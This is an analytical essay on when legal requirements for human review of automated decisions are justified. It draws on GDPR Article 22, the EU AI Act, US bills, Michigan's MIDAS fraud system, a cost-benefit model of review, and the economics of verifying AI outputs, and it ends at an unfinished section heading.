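# When and why human-in-the-loop requirements are justified for automated decisions

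## What a human-in-the-loop requirement demands and what the reviewer is for

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person, called the reviewer, must review an automated decision, approve it or be able to overturn it. An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action, that software determines outright or in practice, without anyone working the matter out afresh. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have written such rules for fields including lending, hiring, medical care and criminal justice.

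Michigan's unemployment office once used software with no human reviewer to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), worked. It flagged a claimant, sent a questionnaire to a mailbox the claimant often did not check, and accused the claimant of fraud. If no answer came, it began taking money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

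A person could have entered this process at several points. In prior review, which happens before a decision takes effect, an employee could have compared the flag with the employer's payroll records and dropped it before the charge went out. While the system ran, a supervisor could have noticed that it was accusing thousands of people and that few were responding, and switched it off. In review on appeal, an officer could have reopened the file of anyone who complained after the charge. Appeal costs the least to run, but it depends on claimants knowing that there is something to appeal, and in Michigan many did not. An agency can also use selective review, checking only some outputs, chosen by risk, by the software's uncertainty or at random.

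Prior human review would not have fully solved the agency's problem, since 44 percent of the accusations that a person did review were still wrong. The gap between 93 and 44 percent doesn't reliably measure what the reviewers achieved, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest to begin with.

In the usual terms, a person "in the loop" takes part in the individual decision, and a person "on the loop" oversees the process and can step in, like the Michigan supervisor. When everyone is "off the loop", the software runs without human involvement or oversight. The boundaries are loose. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in an individual decision made together with an algorithm as in the loop, including many people whom others would describe as on the loop. Their definition doesn't require the person to be effective, so it includes a clerk who signs whatever appears on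 the screen, though other writers insist that the involvement be "meaningful". The wide definition suits a study of existing law, because the law often puts people into decisions without making sure that they can influence the outcome.

### What the laws demand

The best-known requirement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation can therefore either involve a person in the decision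 from the start, so that the processing is not "solely" automated, or rely on one of these two exceptions and offer human intervention afterwards.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human signature took a decision outside the article, a bank could escape it by paying someone to approve whatever the system produced. European data protection authorities partly closed this loophole in 2018 guidelines, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself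 an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It had before it a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would owe her nothing under Article 22. The ruling shifts the focus to who determines the outcome in practice, so scoring still counts as an automated decision if a loan officer has the final say but nearly always follows the score.

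Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify the EU's digital laws. It would let a firm rely on the article's contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of campaign groups, reads the proposal as moving the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position and that talks between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

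The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow software alone to make significant decisions, so long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and afterwards lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

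The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring, education and credit assessment, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to review every output. The Act comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a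 crowd against a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

These requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it did relax a related duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it.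 Organisations now only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without meeting Article 26, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

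The United States has no general federal counterpart. Its requirements come mostly from state legislatures, one sector at a time, and their wording varies. Some bills forbid "solely relying" on AI, others make a human the "final" decision-maker, and others ask for "oversight", "involvement" or "meaningful review". *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts these requirements into four kinds.

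The simplest requirement is human review. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", but doesn't specify how much or what kind. Some bills require even less, only that a company report whether a person takes part. Others exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI if a person has looked at the document, so even a glance can remove the duty to disclose.

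Khan calls the second kind "worker-in-command", in which the worker has a right to reject or change the software's output. The Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let healthcare workers override clinical decision software whenever, in their professional judgement, that is best for the patient.

A third group of bills gives more weight to the reviewer's own evaluation. A 2026 Washington State bill would bar schools from disciplining students based on algorithmic predictions or scores unless a person investigates independently and considers the context. California's SB 947 would impose a similar requirement on employers.

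The last kind reserves particular tasks for people. A 2026 Illinois nursing bill would bar AI from work including nursing assessments, care plans, triage and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. Such a bill goes further than putting a person in the loop because it would forbid the automated decision.

### What the reviewer is for

These laws place a person at different points in the process with different powers, and few of them state what the person is supposed to achieve. No one can judge whether a requirement works until someone specifies that purpose. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, and one reviewer can fill several at once. They spell out what the reviewer needs for only a few of these roles. To correct errors, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. To give genuine reasons, the reviewer needs insight into the machine's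 decision but no power over it. To carry responsibility fairly, the reviewer needs "power, information, judgment, and time". The other entries below are inferences from what each role involves.

| Role | What the reviewer is there to do | Power | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, adapt them to unusual cases, counter bias | To change the result | Facts about the case that do not come from the software; for bias, results across many cases | Enough to work through the case before it does harm |
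| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | To stop it or run it by hand | The system's current state, and a warning of failure | Enough notice to get one's bearings before taking over |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | None over the result | How the system reached it | Enough to understand it and explain it |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person and not as a data record | Disputed: perhaps none, perhaps the power to respond to what the person says | The person's own account | Enough to listen |
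| Accountability | Answer for the decision, legally or morally | The final say | Everything on which the decision turns | Enough to exercise judgement |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | None | None | A signature's worth |
| Friction | Slow the system, or slow its spread | To withhold approval | What is waiting for approval | The delay is the purpose |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in existence | None | None | Paid hours |
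| Interface | Help people deal with the system | To enter data and pass on results | How the system works, and what the user needs | A conversation |

The corrective role covers three tasks that require different knowledge. The first is correcting outputs that are plainly wrong, like most of the Michigan accusations. The second is correcting outputs that are right in general but wrong for the case at hand. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows the patient can quickly correct this. The third task, correcting bias, is harder. If facial recognition misidentifies Black women more often than white men, a reviewer can check each match but will see the pattern only by looking at many matches together. A rule that involves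 a person in each decision separately is therefore poorly suited to revealing bias.

The basis of the dignitary role is disputed. The strong form of the argument holds that a significant decision made by software alone reduces someone to their data, and that having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. In the weaker form, which the three authors suggest may be "more palatable", the human matters because they hear the person out, take account of context and make it possible to contest the result. A law based on the strong form need only require a human decision-maker, while one based on the weaker form must require a human who can respond.

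A reviewer with real authority over a decision can fairly be held accountable for it, but a reviewer without that authority can still take the blame and so shield the people who designed, bought or deployed the system. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". An outsider may not be able to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart, since both have their names on the file.

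Two of the requirements in the table don't call for the reviewer to have any power or information, and a law that requires only "human involvement", like Virginia's, can be satisfied by a reviewer who has neither. The stronger American bills each add something the weakest leave out. Worker-in-command provisions grant power, while provisions that call for the worker's own investigation supply independent information and, by implication, the time to gather it. Either one can be of little use without the other. For example, a nurse who has the right to override a recommendation but has no other information to go on has no particular reason to override it.

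European law requires human involvement both to protect dignity and to correct errors. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces the EU's restriction on automated decisions to a fear that people's "data shadows" would displace the people themselves, which is a dignitary concern. Yet the right to contest a decision under Article 22 also corrects errors. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft, which had the same aim, as largely corrective with a dignitary element. They found it odd that the Act uses the methods of product safety to handle injuries to rights. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but it is much less clear how to test whether someone was treated with respect.

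Roles can also conflict. If an algorithm could sentence more accurately than a judge, keeping the judge might serve the defendant's dignity but make sentencing less accurate, and the authors think that trade could be worth making. The same trade would make no sense for a missile-defence system, because it targets missiles, and dignity belongs to people.

### Why a machine's weakness is not enough

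Legislators often reason more simply that people are good with context, so adding a human reviewer should supply what the software lacks. Software handles rare cases badly because its training data contain few of them. It also relies on proxies that may be wrong, and it misses things that people know but can't put into rules. Crootof and colleagues call the legislators' reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At" that engineers once used to divide up work.

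Both lists can be accurate and the conclusion still false, because joining a person to a machine changes the person's job. Once the software does the routine work, the human mostly watches, and people are poor at staying vigilant for long. Their skills fade without practice, and they depend for information on a screen that may be badly designed. The combination can then fail in ways that neither part would alone. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system could pass control of the steering between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same system. American road safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot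 had handed control back less than a second before impact, so the driver was in the loop but had almost no time to react.

These cases are all accidents, selected because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often adding a person makes matters worse. They also involve fast-moving machinery. A benefits officer with an afternoon to review a file does not have to take over within a second, though long hours of dull checking and a confusing screen are as likely in an office as on a ship. By contrast, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that professionals assisted by software get better results than either people or software alone, and for some years teams of humans and computers did beat both at chess.

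The warning still holds despite these objections if it is read narrowly. A weakness in the software is a reason to look for a remedy, which could be a human reviewer, better software, or no software at all. In Michigan, a 93 percent error rate was at least as good a reason to switch MIDAS off as to hire someone to review its accusations. To justify choosing a reviewer over the other remedies, one has to show that the reviewer would catch the software's errors with the time and information available, and the evidence that reviewers do this is mixed at best.

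All of that assumes that the requirement exists to benefit the person affected by the decision. Most of the nine roles do serve that person when they work as intended: the claimant gains if someone corrects the error, explains the charge, hears the objection or answers for the result. The stand-in role mainly serves the lawmaker who wants to be seen to act, and only the "warm body" role serves the person who holds the job. Khan describes human-in-the-loop provisions both as a safeguard against machine errors and as a vital protection for workers who may lose their jobs. The first aim is the safeguard motive and the second is the job-protection motive, and the same statutory clause can be meant to serve either. A reviewer who catches no errors fails as a safeguard but may still fully achieve the aim of job protection.

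## Working out whether human review is worth its cost

A reviewer assigned to correct errors will fix some wrong outputs, make some right ones wrong, and take up time and money in every case. Review is worthwhile if the benefit of the fixes outweighs the harm from the new errors plus the time and money spent, which can be worked out with a short formula.

### The test

An unchecked output is wrong with probability p, the share of all the system's outputs that are wrong. If the output is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects it with probability d, the detection rate. Each correction avoids the loss L that the error would have caused, so review saves p × d × L per case on average.

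The output is right with probability 1 − p. A reviewer may still change it to a wrong one, and f is the rate of these wrongful overrides. Each causes a loss M, so the average damage is (1 − p) × f × M. Every review also costs c, which covers the reviewer's pay and any harm from the delay. Review pays when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M + c

Suppose a benefits agency's software gets 2 percent of cases wrong and its reviewers catch half of those errors. A mistake in either direction costs $5,000, and a review costs $20. These figures are invented, but they show how easily the net benefit of review can switch between positive and negative. Dollar amounts below are per reviewed case.

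| Cases reviewed | Wrong outputs (p) | Wrongful overrides (f) | Saved by corrections | Lost to overrides | Cost of review | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 1% | $50.00 | $49.00 | $20 | −$19.00 |
| All | 2% | 0.2% | $50.00 | $9.80 | $20 | +$20.20 |
| All | 0.5% | 0.2% | $12.50 | $9.95 | $20 | −$17.45 |
| Riskiest tenth only | 14% | 1% | $350.00 | $43.00 | $20 | +$287.00 |

When reviewers wrongly override 1 percent of correct decisions, review barely reduces the number of errors. In 10,000 cases the software makes 200 errors. The reviewers correct 100 of them but wrongly reverse 98 correct decisions, so the agency spends $200,000 to reduce wrong decisions from 200 to 198. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides can cancel the benefit of a respectable detection rate. If the reviewers wrongly override only 0.2 percent of correct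 decisions, the $19 loss per case becomes a gain of about $20, although they catch no more errors.

Better software can eliminate that gain. With the more careful reviewers, review breaks even when about 1.2 percent of outputs are wrong. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, each review loses about $17. A requirement that made sense when a legislature passed it can therefore become wasteful as the software improves, and it stays in force until someone amends it.

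### Reviewing only some outputs

Errors usually cluster. Suppose that a tenth of the cases contains 70 percent of the errors, and that the reviewers are again the ones who spoil 1 percent of right outputs. In that tenth, 14 percent of outputs are wrong, and reviewing only those cases gains $287 per case. In the remaining cases, fewer than 1 percent of outputs are wrong, and reviewing them would lose about $53 per case. On 10,000 cases, selective review costs $20,000 instead of $200,000 and leaves about 139 wrong decisions instead of 198. Those 139 include 60 errors in cases that no one reviews.

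The agency has to know which tenth to pick. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, a machine should pass a case on instead of answering when its probability of error exceeds the cost of passing the case on divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.4 percent.

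That threshold is right only if the $20 review always gives a correct answer. If reviewers miss half the errors and spoil 1 percent of right outputs, the threshold rises to about 2.7 percent, nearly seven times as high. In a refinement that computer scientists call "learning to defer", the machine also learns from records of the person's past decisions. It then hands over the cases that the person is more likely than the machine to get right. For example, a smudged character that neither can read isn't worth passing on, however unsure the machine is.

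Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such methods treat a person's accuracy as fixed. People change how hard they work, and what they believe, according to which cases they receive and what the software tells them. To measure this response directly, the economists asked 1,501 Americans to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Each statement came with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that of the statements rated 70 percent likely to be true, about 70 percent were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for correct answers.

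They then compared how often people were right at each level of the estimate with how often the software alone would have been right. When the software put the chance at 50 percent, it would have been right half the time, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people were right less often than if they had followed it. The best design was therefore to let the software decide those cases and send the rest to people. This is the review formula with equal losses for both kinds of error and no charge for the reviewer's time.

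A second experiment with new participants tested the design. People classified 68.9 percent of statements correctly without the software's estimates and 72.3 percent when they saw the estimates and decided every case. The software alone would have scored 73.3 percent. Splitting the cases between people and the software raised accuracy to 74.9 percent and cut the human time per statement, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all the benefit came from this split, since showing people the estimates on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

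The participants erred mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrusted the software. Of the statements they reported as definitely false, 29 percent were true. They were amateurs who spent under a minute on each statement, and professionals may err differently. Earlier work that Agarwal co-wrote found that radiologists judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the software too little weight.

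In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from that summer, with web search. Sol alone classifies 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. The best design would still send 13.9 percent of them to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points. If people had to decide every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. The forecast assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. If that assumption is roughly right, a law requiring a person to decide every case would now make results on this task worse, while a law requiring review of uncertain cases would make little difference.

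### Michigan's fraud findings

Selective review needs software that can report a confidence level for each decision, which Michigan's MIDAS could not do. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* that MIDAS followed fixed "logic trees", which treated anyone who failed to answer a questionnaire within 10 or 14 days as having committed fraud. The system could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency, and that intent is the difference between fraud and an honest mistake. A consulting firm had advised that the system should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it make decisions without review.

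The much-quoted 93 percent error rate, reported by the Associated Press (2017), comes from a first check of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The agency later checked the rest. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 percent of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. The fair comparison is between 85 and 44 percent, because the 93 percent figure comes from an earlier stage of the review. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

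The investigators may not have caused the 41-point gap. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency noted in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the cases in the second group had involved contact with the claimant. The first group presumably had a larger share of people who never saw the questionnaire and whom the software found guilty by default.

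The standard for counting a determination as wrong also changed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published partway through the check of the second group, attributed 72 percent of the reversals to a single practice. The agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter to establish that the person worked in a given week, which the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who had followed the agency's rule would still count as mistaken. Another 15 percent of the reversals came from information that the agency obtained only when it contacted the claimant again.

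The human involvement was also not always independent of the software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff who made fraud findings could apply the same logic trees, including the rule that silence meant fraud. Someone who follows the same rule on the same file can catch a mistake in applying it but not a fault in the rule. The classification of cases as human or automated is also open to doubt. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the system's records marked them as automatic, and they had gone through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

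The Michigan figures therefore can't be used to estimate a detection rate, which later studies measure better. They do give a rough error rate of 85 percent, high enough that almost any reviewer would be worth the cost. If we keep the earlier figures of $5,000 per loss and $20 per review, and assume a wrongful override rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who caught one false accusation in a hundred would be worth paying. The real losses could be far larger. After one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, didn't answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

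But the formula only compares review with no review, and Michigan could also have cancelled every computer-only finding. That would have corrected all the false accusations, let off all the real fraudsters and required no reviewers. Using the same invented dollar figures, cancelling gains $3,500 a case, and a reviewer would have to catch about 83 percent of the false accusations to do as well. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later district court opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

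### Why a law might be needed

An organisation may not adopt review voluntarily even when the total benefit exceeds the cost, because L and M include everybody's losses, while the organisation that deploys the software counts only its own. The more careful reviewers in the table produce a net gain of about $20 a case. If the deployer bears a tenth of the losses, it saves about $4 per review and pays $20. It will not review voluntarily unless it bears about half of the losses. Economists call a loss that falls on someone outside the decision an externality, and this one is the main economic argument for a legal requirement.

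In Michigan the deployer's incentives were worse than that, because the errors brought in money. Rachael Kohl, a law professor at Wayne State University, reports that the state's penalty fund grew from $3 million to over $69 million within about a year. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The 2024 approval came more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped, too late to influence the people who had chosen to run the system without review. Two agency supervisors whom claimants had sued paid nothing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly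 established law.

A plain legal rule might have worked sooner. In September 2015 a Labor Department official told the agency's director that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The director replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

The externality argument is weak where the deployer already bears most of the loss, as a bank does when its software approves a loan that the borrower doesn't repay. The bank bears much less of the loss when the software turns down a good applicant, so the case for required review can be stronger for refusals than for approvals.

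A harder problem is that a law can make a firm pay for reviewers without giving it any reason to want good ones. The firm still bears only part of L, so its cheapest response is to hire reviewers who quickly agree with the software, which adds c and leaves d close to zero. Making the firm pay for the errors would address the incentive more directly, if victims could discover and prove them.

### The same balance in constitutional law

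American courts have weighed these quantities for half a century. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his payments ended. He could have a hearing afterwards, but the decision would come more than a year after the payments stopped.

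The Court said that judges should generally consider three factors: the private interest at stake (L), the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the "probable value" of an added safeguard (p and d), and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden (c). Wrongful overrides are not a separate factor, though a court could subtract them from the safeguard's probable value.

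The Court ruled against Eldridge. It thought L was moderate, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and the government would repay anyone who won later. It thought a hearing would add little, because the decision usually rested on written reports from doctors who had examined the claimant. It expected the cost to be substantial, because nearly all claimants would ask for a hearing if they kept their benefits until it took place. The Court also said that money spent on protecting people who were probably ineligible might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

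Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. Someone wrongly removed from welfare could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting, and the outcome often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. L and d were both higher than in the later case, which explains the different result.

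The comparison shows how a later appeal affects the value of reviewing an automated decision beforehand. If an appeal succeeds, L is only the harm done before the error is corrected. If people miss the deadline to appeal, which in Michigan was 30 days, L is the whole loss.

*Mathews* sets a constitutional minimum, and the Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who ran the programme. A legislature can require more review than the Constitution does.

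### What the formula leaves out

Usually nobody knows p. In *Mathews* the parties offered reversal rates as evidence of how often the agency erred, and these ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that claimants took to a hearing. The low figure counts every unchallenged decision as correct, which can badly understate the error rate, as Michigan's fraud cases show. Claimants there took 4,955 cases through the appeals process and left 62,784 unappealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, the reversal rate across all cases would have been about 7 percent. When the agency reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70 percent.

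The number of outputs that reviewers change is also a poor guide to the software's error rate. In the example where review loses $19 a case, reviewers change 198 outputs in 10,000, which almost matches the true error rate of 2 percent. About half of those changes are mistakes, but an agency that saw only the total might conclude that the reviewers were finding the errors. To learn the true rate, p, someone has to check a random sample more carefully than ordinary review allows. If a sample of 1,000 outputs contained 20 errors, the true rate would probably be between about 1 and 3 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the rate is above 1.2 percent, where the more careful reviewers break even. Random review can still be worth paying for even if it corrects too few errors to cover its cost, because the agency can use the results to decide how to handle all the other cases.

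Losses from rare disasters are harder to estimate. If one output in 10,000 causes a loss of $10 million, that adds $1,000 to the expected loss on every case. A reviewer who caught half of these disasters would be worth $500 a case, which would easily justify a $20 review. But a random sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The formula can include such a loss, but ordinary records aren't enough to estimate it, so people with different estimates will disagree about whether to require review.

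Finally, the formula counts a dollar the same no matter who loses it. Reviewers rescue some people and harm others through wrongful overrides, and losing $5,000 does more damage to a household with no savings. The majority in *Mathews* accepted this kind of averaging when it wrote that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan's dissent noted that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, the lender foreclosed on the family's home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. A legislature can give more weight to losses that push people into destitution, or require prior review only for decisions that could cause such losses. Either would justify some reviews that lose money on average.

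## How hard the output is to check, and for whom

The review formula takes the reviewer's detection rate as given, but that rate depends heavily on how hard the output is to check. Outputs that are harder to check have a greater need for a human reviewer only up to a point. A clerk with the payroll records can spot a wrong benefit payment in minutes, but nobody can tell whether one defendant's risk score is right by looking at it.

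### Three questions to ask about an output

A machine may be able to check an output, a person may be able to check it at a reasonable cost, and the outcome may later show whether it was right. Often only some of these are true of a given output. A machine check here means comparing the output with something more reliable than another AI model's opinion, such as the rules of logic, a test or a database.

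| Output | Can a machine check it? | Can a person check it at a reasonable cost? | Will the outcome show whether it was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, every step | Yes, for what remains: whether the formal statement says what people meant | No need to wait |
| Code with tests | Yes, for the behaviour that the tests cover | Yes for a small change, slowly for a large one | Often, though some faults stay hidden for years |
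| Legal citation | Partly: a database shows whether the case exists | Yes, by reading the case to see whether it supports the point | Only if the opponent or the judge looks it up |
| Benefit calculation | The arithmetic, yes; the facts, only against existing records | Yes, with payroll records or a call to the claimant | Rarely: an underpaid claimant may never find out |
| Diagnosis | Seldom | Often, by examining the patient or ordering another test | Often, but sometimes too late to help |
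| Prediction of reoffending | Only the data entry and the arithmetic | The criminal record, yes; the risk itself, no | Only for people whom the court releases, and only across many of them |
| A week's work by an AI agent | Some parts | Perhaps only by spending days on it | Soon for some parts, after months for others |

Even the output that is easiest to check needs some human review. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so nobody has to reread thousands of lines. But it can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so a mathematician still has to read that statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

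Predictions of reoffending are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose software puts a defendant's risk at 30 percent, and the court releases the defendant, who commits no crime. The score may still have been right, since it implied a 70 percent chance that the defendant would not reoffend. Testing the score requires a large group of released people who received it. If it is accurate, about 300 of every 1,000 should reoffend. Courts also never learn what the people they kept in custody would have done if released.

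### When difficulty is a reason for review

Human review makes sense as a safeguard against errors when machine checks can miss some of them and a person can still tell right from wrong. If a machine check covers everything that could go wrong, a reviewer adds cost and may overrule correct answers. If the reviewer can't tell right from wrong, they will change right and wrong outputs at the same rate (d equals f in the review formula). When both kinds of error are equally harmful, such changes do more harm than good unless over half of the outputs are wrong. A sensible reviewer in that position approves every output unchanged, which makes the review a formality.

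A benefit calculation meets both conditions. Software multiplies hours by rates correctly, but it may have the wrong hours, and a person can find that out by phoning the employer. Michigan's fraud findings also met both conditions, because an investigator who talked to the claimant had a fair chance of judging intent correctly.

The reoffending score seems to fail the second condition, yet a reviewer might notice a serious error in it, such as the software having used the record of someone else with the same name. So the questions apply to the parts of an output as well as to the whole. A law could require a person to confirm that the record belongs to the right person, which would take less work and be more useful than asking a judge to second-guess a percentage.

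How hard an output is to check also depends on who checks it. A claimant knows whether they worked in a given week, while an official has to investigate. For such facts, the simplest check is often to show the claimant what the software assumed and make it easy to correct. In the SCHUFA case, a loan officer would have struggled to review a score that the lender could not explain.

Where nobody can judge the individual output, lawmakers can require testing. This measures how often the software errs across many cases with known outcomes, though it can't identify which new outputs are wrong. If errors show up quickly and someone can undo them, lawmakers can let the software run on a small scale and wait for outcomes. If neither is possible, because the harm is permanent or nobody ever finds out whether the output was right, they can only limit the software's use. Adding a reviewer who can't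 judge the output can make things worse, because the people affected will think that somebody has checked it.

### Why firms deploy work that nobody has checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around the difference between doing work and checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) For each task they compare two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

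wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether an output was good. It can be milliseconds for code that won't compile or years for an investment in a start-up. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out.

A firm automates a task if the software costs less than a worker's wage. It checks the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

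| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Software costs less than a worker** | Safe Industrial Zone: automate and check | Runaway Risk Zone: automate without checking |
| **A worker costs less than software** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

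Much of the case for regulation concerns the Runaway Risk Zone, and the law helps determine which tasks fall into it. A firm that bears only a small part of the harm from errors budgets little for checking. If a statute makes it bear the whole loss, the same task can move into the Safe Industrial Zone, even though checking is no easier. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, along with monitoring tools that shorten the feedback delay. They add that firms underinvest in checking partly because competitors can use the resulting tools and precedents for free.

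Hiring better reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of checking. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. If experts' wages rise faster than their checking speed, experts will end up in fields where liability is high, such as healthcare and finance, and firms in other fields will check only a sample of outputs or none at all.

All of this is theory, since Catalini and colleagues assume the form of these relationships and don't estimate the wages, budgets, delays or experience from data. Their forecast that unchecked work will keep growing follows from their assumptions that computing power grows without limit and that human experience can't keep pace.

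The cost formula also merges two of the questions in the first table. Looking up a citation takes ten minutes, even if a judge would not have noticed the mistake for a year. Catalini and colleagues use the longer delay because someone remains liable until the truth emerges, but a quick check would remove most of that risk. The time needed for the quickest reliable check is therefore more useful for judging a review requirement.

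### Routine work and new work

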